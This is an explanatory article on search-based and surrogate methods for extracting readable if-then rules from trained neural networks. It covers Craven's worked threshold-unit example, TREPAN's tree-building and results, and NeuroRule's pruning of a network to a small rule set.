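# Extracting rules from trained neural networks: search-based methods and what their rules show

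## What it means to extract rules from a trained network

Rule extraction is the translation of a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. A neural network turns inputs, such as the measurements in a patient's file, into an answer, such as a diagnosis, by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples. The answers are often accurate, but someone who looks inside the network for the reason behind a diagnosis finds only multiplications and additions. A doctor can dispute a rule like "if a tumour is wider than 2 cm and has an irregular edge, then it is malignant", or apply it without a computer.

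Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These two demands often conflict, because a description that reproduces every decision may run to thousands of rules, while one of five lines will probably differ from the network on some decisions.

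Search-based extractors generate candidate rules and test each one against the network or a part of it. Surrogate learners instead train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs.

### Units, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate whatever the inputs are. An activation function then converts the total into the unit's output. The simplest is a threshold, which outputs 1 if the total exceeds 0 and 0 otherwise. Most networks use functions that suit training better. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), maps any total s into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear function (ReLU) outputs s when s is positive and 0 otherwise.

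The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. Most extraction methods target feedforward networks, in which numbers pass only from input to output. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the error on the examples. After training, everything the network has learned is in its weights and biases, together with its connections and activation functions.

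Even a small network has many parameters. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracted rules from medical classifiers with layers of 32, 16 and 2 units. With 30 measurements per patient as input, such a network has 1,504 weights and 50 biases.

Weights are also hard to interpret because their effects interact. A positive weight pushes a unit's sum up and a negative one pushes it down, but hidden units combine several inputs and transform the sum nonlinearly, so the effect of one input on the final answer can depend on the values of the others and can even change direction. We cannot tell from a weight of 0.8 between age and a hidden unit whether being older raises the predicted risk. Hidden units also usually don't represent anything with a name. Craven explains that a feature that is meaningful to an expert is often spread over the activations of many hidden units,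 while each of those units contributes to several such features. Researchers call this a distributed representation, and Thrun designed an extraction method for networks that have it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*.

### A unit small enough to check by hand

Craven illustrates what a rule is with a single threshold unit. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9:

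sum = 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9

The output y is 1 if the sum exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise.

A rule consists of an if-part, made up of one or more conditions, and a conclusion. The candidate rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y = 1" has three conditions, which fix three of the inputs. These inputs contribute 6 + 4 + 0, and the bias brings the sum down to 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open. If x3 is true, it adds 4, while x4 adds nothing either way because its weight is 0. The sum is therefore 1 or 5, and the unit outputs 1 in both cases. The rule is therefore valid, meaning that its conclusion matches the unit's output on every input it covers.

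Dropping "not x5" leaves the shorter rule "if x1 and x2, then y = 1", which covers twice as many inputs, but the sum now ranges from −3 to 5. When x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, the sum is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the output is 0 and the rule is wrong. Dropping x2 instead also makes the rule invalid, because the sum is −3 when only x1 is true. So does dropping x1, because the sum is −5 when only x2 is true. A valid rule is maximally general if dropping any one of its conditions makes it invalid. Such a rule has no unnecessary conditions, but it does not necessarily cover more inputs than other valid rules. The rule "if x1 and x2 and x4 and not x5, then y = 1" is also valid, but it is not maximally general because it stays valid without x4.

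A search through the possible combinations of conditions finds two more maximally general rules for y = 1: "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and x3 and not x5". The unit outputs 1 on eight of its 32 possible inputs, and the three rules together cover exactly those eight. The rules also show that the unit can output 1 without x2 but not without x1. This is hard to see from the weights, where x1 seems to count one and a half times as much as x2.

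Craven points out that an exact translation always exists when the inputs and answers come from finite lists, because one could write a separate rule for each possible input. This is impractical, since thirty true-or-false inputs already allow more than a billion combinations. An extractor therefore has to find a set of rules short enough to read.

Larger networks usually have graded outputs, so they need one more convention for what counts as a "yes". If a logistic function replaces the threshold in the example, sums of 1 and −3 become outputs of about 0.73 and 0.05. The same three rules hold if the user treats anything above 0.5 as y = 1. In a network with one output unit per class, the user usually picks the class with the highest output. An extracted rule describes the network together with such a convention, so changing the cut-off can make a valid rule false even if the weights stay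 the same.

### Forms of rule

The rules above are conjunctive: they apply when all their conditions hold. Extractors also produce other forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive | If age is below 40 and blood pressure is below 130, then low risk |
| M-of-N | If at least 2 of these 3 hold (smoker, diabetic, over 60), then high risk |
| Oblique | If 2 × age + blood pressure is above 250, then high risk |
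| Fuzzy | If blood pressure is high and age is low, then refer to a specialist |

Decision trees fit into the same scheme, since each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a conjunctive rule.

One M-of-N rule can replace many conjunctive rules. "At least 5 of these 10 conditions" replaces 252, one for each way of choosing five conditions out of ten. The three rules for Craven's unit likewise reduce to "x1, and at least 2 of (x2, x3, not x5)". However, the set of inputs to which an M-of-N rule applies can have a complicated shape, which Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, describe as hard to analyse.

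Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. They suit data in which a slanted boundary separates two classes, which conjunctive rules would have to approximate with many small steps. But adding age to blood pressure gives a quantity with no obvious meaning, and Duch and colleagues liken this to mixing apples with oranges. In the extreme case, an oblique rule explains nothing because it merely copies out the weights. For the example unit, such a rule is "If 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 is above 9, then y = 1", which is exact and one line long.

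Fuzzy rules replace true and false with degrees. If a blood pressure is "high" to degree 0.7 and an age is "low" to degree 0.5, a rule requiring both usually applies to degree 0.35, the product of the two. This avoids the jump at a sharp threshold, where patients with blood pressures of 129 and 131 get different answers, but the reader has to know how the designer defined "high". Conjunctive and M-of-N rules matter most for search-based extraction because a program can list their conditions and test one combination at a time.

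### What people want the rules for

Some users have to rely on a particular network's decisions, perhaps in medical diagnosis, and want to know how it arrives at them. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, mention that such a user might look for kinds of input that the network gets wrong and kinds that it gets right on grounds people would reject as unethical. Test scores reveal the errors but not the unethical grounds, which is a fairly strong argument for looking at rules.

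Others use the network as a tool for understanding the data. Duch and colleagues contrast weather forecasting, where the goal is a good prediction, with climate change, where understanding the factors behind the change matters even more. A medical researcher, for example, hopes that the network has learned an unnoticed relationship between symptoms and disease, and wants it in a form that colleagues can test.

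A third use is to revise rules that experts already have. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built such rules into a network's initial weights, trained the network on examples, and then extracted the revised rules.

Safety is another reason to extract rules. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) considers it mandatory that people be able to inspect a learning system's internal states before using it in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. The extraction algorithms of the time "decompiled" a network into rules that an engineer could compare with a specification, but they did not prove that the network met it. Diederich puts this at about halfway to verification. That seems generous unless the rules are valid, because a rule set that agrees with the network on most inputs doesn't show what the network does on the rest,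 where accidents may well happen.

Finally, the rules can replace the network. *Bern2Edge* (2026) does this to save hardware. On a small programmable chip, with the standard Adult data set, the extracted rules used 30 of the chip's arithmetic blocks regardless of the original network's size, while a version of the network built from lookup tables used up to 301.

A rule set can succeed for one of these purposes and fail for another. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) makes this point by separating rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks. Someone who uses a network as a step towards an accurate, readable model should judge the rules by their accuracy, while someone who wants to know how the network works should judge them by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. The two measures conflict wherever the network makes a mistake,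 because a rule that agrees with the network there is also wrong.

Accurate rules are easily mistaken for a faithful description of the network. Kodavanti and colleagues report that their rules sometimes classify patients better than the network they came from, especially patients with extreme values. That is good for a clinic that plans to use the rules, but it is a problem for an auditor examining the network, because the rules misdescribe the network wherever they are right and it is wrong.

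### The 1995 taxonomy, and two words that changed meaning

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their taxonomy compares methods on five dimensions:

- the forms of rule that a method can express;
- its "translucency", meaning how far it looks inside the network;
- its "portability", meaning whether it works on any network or needs a special design or training procedure;
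- the quality of the rules;
- the computing effort.

Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by translucency alone. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and find rules that link its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. DEDEC, for example, uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance and then learns rules from the top-ranked inputs. These labels do not separate search-based extractors from surrogate learners, since all three classes include both.

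The words "local" and "global" are each used in two senses. In Craven's thesis, a local method extracts rules unit by unit, and a global method extracts rules that run from the network's inputs to its outputs. In current usage, a local explanation concerns the network's decision on one particular input, and a global explanation concerns its behaviour on all inputs. The same algorithm can therefore be local in one sense and global in the other. Duch, in *Understanding the data*, lists the KT algorithm, a unit-level search from the 1990s, as a local method. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, count it among those that give global explanations. Each label is correct under its own definition. By the current definition, 78 of the 81 methods in the 2023 review are global and 3 are local, but many of the 78 would be local by Craven's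 definition.

### From 1988 to the present

The first methods date from 1988. Zhou traces the field to Stephen Gallant, who used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Users expected to be able to ask for a justification of that advice, so Gallant extracted rules from the network to provide one. In the same year, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published a search-based method for a medical diagnosis network. The choice of if-then rules therefore came partly from conventional expert systems, which already stored their knowledge in that form.

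Many more methods followed in the 1990s, and NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks, held a workshop on rule extraction in 1996. Research on the subject then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest. Research picked up again when deep learning, the training of networks with many hidden layers, revived the complaint that nobody could say how the networks reached their answers.

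The methods did not carry over easily to deep networks. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) lists 14 algorithms, one of which, DeepRED, was designed for them. Seven years later, El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 distinct methods in 89 papers, and most of the methods still suited networks with few layers. (Ciatto and colleagues counted 132, but they included methods for other kinds of trained model.) According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), even the more recent unit-level methods typically work only on very small networks, because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

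Kodavanti and colleagues search by simulated evolution, breeding and mutating whole rule sets. Their method, NeuroRule, is different from the older NeuroRule that appears in surveys, and it can work without the original training data, which Craven's definition of the task assumed would be available. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead builds networks from which one can, under certain conditions, read off a logical formula exactly. It justifies this by saying that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That is too strong as a general claim, since the three rules for Craven's unit leave no gap. It is much closer to the truth for large networks with continuous inputs, because a rule set that matched every decision would usually be too long for anyone to read.

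## Choosing between search and other ways of obtaining rules

A search-based extractor consists of a rule space, an order in which to explore it, and a test for each candidate. A conjunctive rule over true-or-false inputs can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs give 3^n possible if-parts. Craven's five-input unit has 243 candidates for the conclusion y = 1, and a network with 30 such inputs has about 200 trillion.

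Craven orders the space of possible rules by generality. The rule with no conditions is at the top and applies to every input. Each condition added moves one step down and halves the number of inputs covered, until the rules at the bottom cover one input each. An extractor can start at the top and add conditions, start from a known case at the bottom and drop them, or work from both ends. Several paths lead to the same rule ("x1 and x2" lies below both "x1" and "x2"), so extractors fix an order for the conditions to avoid visiting a rule twice. The ordering also saves tests, because every rule below a valid rule is valid too, and it follows that every rule above an invalid one is invalid.

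An exact test proves that a rule is valid, while a sampled test runs the network on some of the inputs the rule covers and looks for an exception. Some extractors instead score each candidate rule, for example by the share of covered inputs on which it agrees with the network, and keep the best.

Most search programs stop when they reach a goal, as a route planner does once it finds a good route. A rule search continues until it has found all, or at least most, of the maximally general rules. In Craven's unit, the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y = 1" covers four of the eight inputs that produce a 1, so an extractor that stopped there would miss the other four.

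### The alternatives to search

El Mekkaoui and colleagues sort extraction methods into five families. The largest is search, which they call "explore & test". Another, "induced models", contains the surrogate learners, most of which imitate the network across all inputs. LORE imitates it only around a single case, by generating similar cases, recording the network's outputs and fitting a small tree to them.

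Attribution methods estimate how strongly each input affects an output and turn the estimates into rules. The causal index, from 1990, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. A large positive total suggests a rule such as "if x2 is large, then the output is large". This takes little computation, but one number per input cannot express that x2 matters only when x5 is false.

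Optimisation methods look for the input that gives one class the highest output. The review's examples do this with ant-colony algorithms and artificial immune systems. These methods need the network's weights and, according to the review, are unsuitable for deep networks because each extra hidden layer makes the function harder to maximise. Hybrid methods combine techniques. Neurolinear, for instance, describes the hidden units with inequalities over weighted inputs, then searches for rules that link those units to the output.

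All three classes of the 1995 taxonomy include both search-based extractors and surrogate learners, in different proportions. The table below counts the entries in the review's tables, where a few methods appear more than once.

| Family | Unit-level | Whole-network, answers only | Whole-network, using internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Induced models | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Attribution | 1 | 3 | 5 |
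| Optimisation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Search is most often used on individual units, probably because a single unit is much easier to analyse than a whole network. But G-REX uses a genetic algorithm to search for rules that describe the whole network, without using its weights, while DeepRED and ECLAIRE extract rules from the network's internals by training decision trees. Anyone using a rule set therefore has to find out separately which part of the network the rules describe and how they were extracted.

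### Extraction as a learning problem

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. In ordinary machine learning, examples are often scarce because someone has to supply the right answer for each one. When the target is a trained network, the learner can get answers for as many inputs as it chooses by running the network on them. Their algorithms learned conjunctive and M-of-N rules, and in their experiments the method was more efficient than conventional search. Duch's tutorial *Understanding the data* lists it as REAL, for "Rule Extraction As Learning".

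The method was closer to search than this name suggests. According to Craven, it relied on subset queries, which establish whether all the inputs in a region belong to a given class. A rule's conditions describe such a region, so a subset query tests a candidate rule. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore list the method under stochastic search, although its authors described it differently. That seems right, since a program that proposes rules and tests each one against the network is searching, however it generates them.

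Craven's next method, TREPAN, moved further from search. The 1994 method produced separate rules, and as they accumulated, it became harder to find inputs that no rule covered. TREPAN grows a decision tree, which assigns a class to every possible input from the start. It also replaces subset queries with queries about single inputs, which take less computation and work on almost any model. The region tests available for multi-layer networks, by contrast, could fail to confirm a valid rule unless it included unnecessary conditions.

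### How TREPAN builds a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm uses the network only as an oracle, which returns the class of any input the algorithm submits. The version described here is the fuller one from Craven's thesis.

TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true classes with the network's predictions, because the tree it builds should describe the network, including its mistakes. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every input the same class. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf and splits it in two.

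It picks the leaf N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. Craven calls this best-first growth, and it lets the user stop at any size and still have a tree that covers all inputs.

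An ordinary tree learner runs short of data in the lower parts of a tree, which few training examples reach. Before choosing a split at a node, TREPAN therefore generates artificial cases and queries the network about them until the node has a fixed minimum number of cases, which Craven set at 10,000. The artificial cases must satisfy the conditions on the path from the root to the node. TREPAN draws each input's value separately, using that input's distribution in the training data.

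An M-of-N split on the path makes this harder, because a case can satisfy it in several ways. In Craven's example, a node receives cases in which x1 is above 0.4 and at least one of two further conditions holds: x1 is below 0.6, or x2 is true. If x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 is true half the time, a case with x1 above 0.4 has a 1/3 chance of meeting the first condition and a 1/2 chance of meeting the second. TREPAN randomly picks one condition to enforce, in proportion to these chances, so it picks the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. It then draws the remaining values freely. To keep this step easy, TREPAN never uses the same input in two M-of-N splits on one path.

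To find a split, TREPAN starts with the single condition that most reduces the uncertainty about the network's answer. It then tries adding other conditions to improve the split, either keeping M fixed or raising it by one, so "2 of (x1, x2)" can become "2 of (x1, x2, x3)" or "3 of (x1, x2, x3)". The algorithm keeps the two best candidates at each stage. Keeping only one could miss the right split. For example, if the network's function is "at least 2 of (not x1, not x2, not x3)", the single conditions "x1" and "not x1" separate the cases equally well, but only "not x1" leads to the right split. This surrogate learner therefore contains a small search of its own, but that search scores its candidates on a sample and ends with one good split.

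A node stays a leaf if its cases almost certainly belong to one class. When all the cases seen so far have the same class, the number required is

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the share of exceptions that the user tolerates and z depends on the required confidence (2.33 for 99%). For ε = 0.05, TREPAN needs 103 agreeing cases. With 10,000 agreeing cases, the possible share of exceptions falls to about 0.05%, but it never reaches zero.

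TREPAN also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven set at 31 splits. It then uses held-out examples to measure the fidelity of each tree in the sequence it has grown, and selects the one with the highest fidelity. Finally, it merges any branches that lead only to leaves of the same class.

### What the trees achieved in 1996

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks: recognising protein-coding DNA, diagnosing heart disease, predicting the stress in English words, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins), diagnosing telephone faults, and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, he also trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, directly on the data. The table gives averages on test cases, and "conditions" is the total number of conditions listed in a tree's splits.

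| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN splits | TREPAN conditions | C4.5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 | 7.0 |
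| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all six tasks, although the differences on promoters and voting were not statistically significant. Craven chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees, since there is little reason to extract rules otherwise, so these results do not show how common the advantage is. Löfström and Johansson report that many studies have found the same advantage. Part of the advantage may come from the M-of-N splits, since a tree learner that used such splits on the raw data reached 85.3% on word stress and beat TREPAN.

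A fidelity of 89% means the tree and the network disagree on about one case in nine. Craven considers the extracted trees generally as comprehensible as those of C4.5. This is hard to accept for the promoter task, where the extracted tree had fewer than 12 splits but listed more than 100 conditions in them, compared with 7 in the C4.5 tree. The networks for that task gave significant weight to many of the 57 inputs, and a small tree can't reproduce this.

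Two further experiments show where the disagreements occur. One network, trained by other researchers, predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five splits agreed with it on the direction of about 80% of the daily changes. Craven attributes the low figure to days on which the network predicted almost no change. The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, and a tree with four splits agreed with it on 89% to 92% of decisions. Most of the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing as about equally good. Such a tree is adequate for someone who wants the main outlines of a policy, but not for an auditor interested in borderline cases, where it tends to disagree with the network.

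Craven also removed parts of TREPAN to see what each contributed. Without artificial cases, fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters but rose on telephone faults, from 89.3% to over 95%. The inputs of the telephone task depend strongly on one another, but TREPAN draws each value separately, so it was querying the networks about combinations that would rarely or never occur. Drawing values uniformly, without regard to the training data, made fidelity much lower still on this task. More queries therefore help only if the artificial cases resemble real ones. Best-first growth had no clear effect on fidelity and mainly gave finer control over tree size.

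These networks were small by current standards. The largest models in the experiments were the groups of 20 networks for telephone faults, and each group had about 10,800 weights and biases in total.

### Guarantees, cost and access

The main reason to choose search is that a rule that passes an exact test is guaranteed to hold even on inputs that nobody has observed. A surrogate's fidelity is an average over a sample, so it does not guarantee that any particular rule holds. For some surrogate trees, learning theory gives a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the tree disagrees with the network on only a small share of inputs from the same distribution as the sample. Craven found no such result that covered TREPAN. The closest was for T2, an algorithm that finds a tree with two levels of splits that is nearly as good as any other tree of that size, but even the best two-level tree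 may describe the network badly.

A search that tests rules on random samples also loses the guarantee. The rule "if x1 and x2, then y = 1" is invalid for Craven's unit, but it fails on only two of the eight inputs it covers, so it passes a test of three random queries 42% of the time. In a larger space, exceptions can be much rarer, and a rule that fails on one covered input in 10,000 passes a test of 1,000 random queries about 90% of the time. Anyone judging rules from a search-based extractor should therefore find out how it tested them. One can also combine the approaches by reading rules off a surrogate tree and running an exact test on the ones that matter.

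Valid rules may not cover every input. A search that stops early or considers only short rules leaves some inputs without a rule, whereas a tree always gives an answer.

With many inputs, surrogates are more practical than search because they need less computation. Doubling the number of true-or-false inputs squares the number of possible rules. For 30 inputs, limiting rules to three conditions cuts the candidates from 200 trillion to 34,281, but a limit of two would miss every rule for y = 1 in Craven's small unit. Craven calculated that TREPAN's work per split grows at most with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies this bound by eight. With single-condition splits, the work grows only linearly for a tree of given depth.

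Limited access to the network can rule out some methods, however much computing power is available. Unit-level extraction, optimisation and exact tests need the weights. Surrogates like TREPAN and searches with sampled tests need only the network's outputs, so they also work on a model offered as an online service.

Real-valued inputs are awkward for search because a program cannot list every possible threshold. Most searches require someone to divide each input into ranges beforehand, and a badly placed boundary hides the point at which the network's answer changes. TREPAN chooses thresholds as it runs, halfway between neighbouring training values that have different classes. Thrun's search also avoids fixed ranges by starting from a training case and widening the interval around each value for as long as the rule passes the test.

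Surrogates also give more control over the size of the result. In a search, the network determines how many maximally general rules exist, and the user can only delete some afterwards, which reduces coverage. Unit-level methods tend to produce larger rule sets as the number of units grows, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Craven compared TREPAN with a unit-level method for M-of-N rules on the same networks. For word stress, the unit-level rules contained 662 conditions on average and TREPAN's trees contained 72, at nearly the same fidelity (91.5% and 92.1%). For promoters, both contained about 120, and the trees had higher fidelity (91.7% against 89.3%). The comparison covers only two algorithms and two tasks, so it is weak evidence about the two families of methods as a whole.

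In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend that rules for deep networks come from surrogates that use only the network's outputs. They start from four properties that Thrun considered desirable: a method should work on any architecture, work after any training procedure, produce correct rules, and express them compactly. Surrogates clearly have the first two properties but not the third. El Mekkaoui and colleagues warn that surrogates are approximations that may describe the network incompletely or inaccurately. Their recommendation makes sense as advice about what is feasible, but it gives up correctness.

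### A short decision guide

| Situation | Family to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule must hold without exception, and the weights are available | Search with an exact test | No other option here proves that a rule is valid |
| The question is what activates one particular unit | Unit-level search | A single unit has a much smaller rule space than the network |
| Only the network's answers are available | Surrogate, or search with sampled tests | Neither needs the weights, and neither gives a guarantee |
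| The network has many inputs, some real-valued, and someone wants an overview | Surrogate tree with a size limit | The cost stays manageable, and the tree covers every input |
| Someone wants the reason for one decision | Local surrogate such as LORE, or a search that starts from that case and drops conditions | Neither has to describe the rest of the network |
| There are too many inputs to search | Attribution first, then search | A ranking of the inputs shrinks the rule space, though it may drop an input that matters only in combination |
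| The rules will replace the network | Surrogate, compared with a tree trained directly on the data | Accuracy matters here, and the extra step should improve it |

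## Preparing the network and its inputs

Before a search starts, someone has to decide which inputs the rules may use, how to divide real-valued inputs into ranges, and which output counts as the network's decision. Most unit-level searches also need hidden units that act like on/off switches, which ordinary training often doesn't produce.

### Inputs, ranges and decisions

Most extraction methods expect binary or categorical inputs, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, so other inputs have to be converted first. A common conversion is thermometer coding. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule: A Connectionist Approach to Data Mining*, used it on artificial records of people with nine attributes, such as salary, age and house value. They cut salary into six ranges, with boundaries at every multiple of 25,000 up to 125,000, and coded it with six binary inputs. The lowest range is 000001,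 the next is 000011, and so on up to 111111. Each input stands for a test such as "salary is at least 50,000". A rule can then describe salaries from 50,000 to 100,000 with two conditions, that "at least 50,000" is true and "at least 100,000" is false. With a separate input for each range, a conjunctive rule would have to exclude the other four ranges one by one.

The boundaries between ranges limit what the network can learn. Ranges of 30,000 would put salaries of 45,000 and 55,000 together, so the network could not change its answer at 50,000. Finer ranges reduce this problem but increase the number of possible rules. The nine attributes already became 86 binary inputs, which allow about 10^41 if-parts. The network could instead be trained on exact values, which are divided into ranges afterwards, but then a boundary may miss the point at which the network's answer changes.

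Coded inputs also depend on one another. Six binary inputs that code a salary have 64 possible settings, but only six of those settings correspond to a salary. A search that ignores this can produce rules that no case satisfies. Lu and colleagues had to discard a rule for people who were both under 40 and at least 60. Such a search can also reject a good rule because of an exception that cannot occur.

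A unit-level search usually looks for the conditions under which an output unit is on. If a network with three classes gives outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, it picks the first class, although no output exceeds 0.5. Craven mentions such networks as a case where treating output units as on or off works badly. For these networks, the search has to look for conditions under which one output exceeds the others.

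### The on-or-off assumption

Most unit-level searches assume that every hidden unit has an activation near 1 (on) or near 0 (off). Each connection then contributes its full weight or nothing, so the search only has to find sets of weights that are certain to exceed the next unit's threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, consider the assumption "not particularly restrictive", because a slight change to the logistic function makes units behave almost like step functions. Craven has more reservations about it, because hidden units in trained networks often use graded values.

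Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 0.48 and connect with a weight of 1 to an output unit whose threshold is 0.9. Both hidden units count as off, so the extracted rules treat the sum as 0 and predict that the output unit stays off. The real sum is 0.96, so the output unit fires. The rules can also wrongly predict that an output unit fires. Two hidden units at 0.6 count as on, which gives a sum of 2, but their real sum of 1.2 would not fire an output unit with a threshold of 1.5.

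The assumption doesn't make sense for ReLU units, because their output has no maximum, so they are never "fully on". Lal and Mithal (2022) developed NN2Rules, a unit-level method that works with both ReLU units and nearly binary ones. They show that its rules give the same prediction as the network on every input.

To check a network, one can run it on the training data and record the activations of each hidden unit. If nearly all of them lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, the assumption is plausible. A more direct test is to round every hidden activation to 0 or 1, recompute the output, and count how many decisions change. For a single output unit with incoming weights w_j, activations a_j and rounded activations r_j, rounding changes the sum by at most

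|w_1|·|a_1 − r_1| + |w_2|·|a_2 − r_2| + …

Rounding cannot change the decision if the possible change in the sum is smaller than the distance between the rounded sum and the threshold. In the example with two units at 0.48, the possible change is 0.96 and the distance is 0.9, so rounding could change the decision.

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, compare each unit with patterns in which every weight is p, −p or 0, and treat a small p as a warning that the unit's output may often be between on and off. For example, the pattern for "at least 2 of 3" has three weights of p and a bias of −1.5p. When exactly two inputs are true, the sum is 0.5p, and a logistic unit outputs 0.92 if p is 5 but only 0.62 if p is 1.

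### Steeper units and weight penalties

The simplest remedy is a steeper activation function. Towell and Shavlik multiply the sum by 5 or more before applying the logistic function, which changes what the network computes. In the example, an activation of 0.48 comes from a sum of −0.08. Multiplying the sum by 5 gives −0.4, and the activation falls to 0.40. The two hidden units now contribute 0.80 in total, so the output unit no longer fires. The rules and the network agree, but only because the network's output has changed. Towell and Shavlik therefore retrain the biases with the steeper function while keeping the weights fixed. Their MofN method needs this retraining anyway, because it first replaces groups of similar weights with their averages.

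Penalties discourage undesirable weights or activations by adding to the network's error during training. The best-known penalty, weight decay, shrinks all weights towards 0, which makes it easier to find unnecessary connections. But small weights also keep the sums near 0, where a logistic unit is halfway between on and off, so weight decay can make the on-or-off assumption less accurate. A method by Blasig, which Craven describes, avoids this by pushing weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and biases towards odd multiples of 3. Once they reach these values, true-or-false inputs always give a sum that is an odd multiple of 3, so the activation is always above 0.95 or below 0.05. Alexander and Mozer penalised in-between activations directly in one of their tests.

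### NeuroRule: pruning and clustering

Lu and colleagues' system, NeuroRule, combines penalties, pruning, retraining and the clustering of hidden activations. (The 2026 NeuroRule of Kodavanti and colleagues involves no pruning or analysis of units.) In their worked example, a person belongs to Group A in three situations:

- age below 40 and salary from 50,000 to 100,000;
- age from 40 to 59 and salary from 75,000 to 125,000;
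- age 60 or over and salary from 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else belongs to Group B. The training set had 1,000 records, with a 5% random perturbation. The network had 86 binary inputs, a constant input for the biases, four hidden units and two output units.

The main penalty for a weight w is proportional to βw²/(1 + βw²), where β is a positive constant. It rises quickly for small weights but levels off for large ones, so it pushes small weights to 0 and barely affects large ones. A second term, ordinary weight decay, keeps large weights from growing without limit.

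After training, NeuroRule looks for connections to remove. Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit, and v the largest weight, ignoring signs, from that hidden unit to an output unit. NeuroRule removes the connection if

|v·w| ≤ 4η₂

where η₂ is the change in output that the user tolerates. The 4 comes from the slopes of the activation functions. The hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function from −1 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, so removing the connection changes the hidden activation by at most |w| and an output unit's sum by at most |v·w|. The slope of the logistic function in the output units never exceeds 1/4, so the output changes by at most η₂. If the output was within η₁ of its target, and η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5, the network still classifies the case correctly.

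This guarantee covers removing one connection, but NeuroRule removes all qualifying connections in a single round, and the changes can add up. If no connection qualifies, it removes the one with the smallest product anyway. NeuroRule therefore retrains the network after each round and stops when accuracy falls below a limit, which Lu and colleagues set at 90%.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
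|---|---|---|
| Links | 386 | 17 |
| Binary inputs in use | 86 | 7 |
| Hidden units | 4 | 3 |
| Training accuracy | Above 96.3%, exact figure not reported | 96.3% |
| Test accuracy | Not reported | 100% |

The figure of 386 links is probably an error, since Lu and colleagues' formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. By either count, pruning removed over 95% of the links. Seven binary inputs allow only 2,187 if-parts, which a program can check almost instantly.

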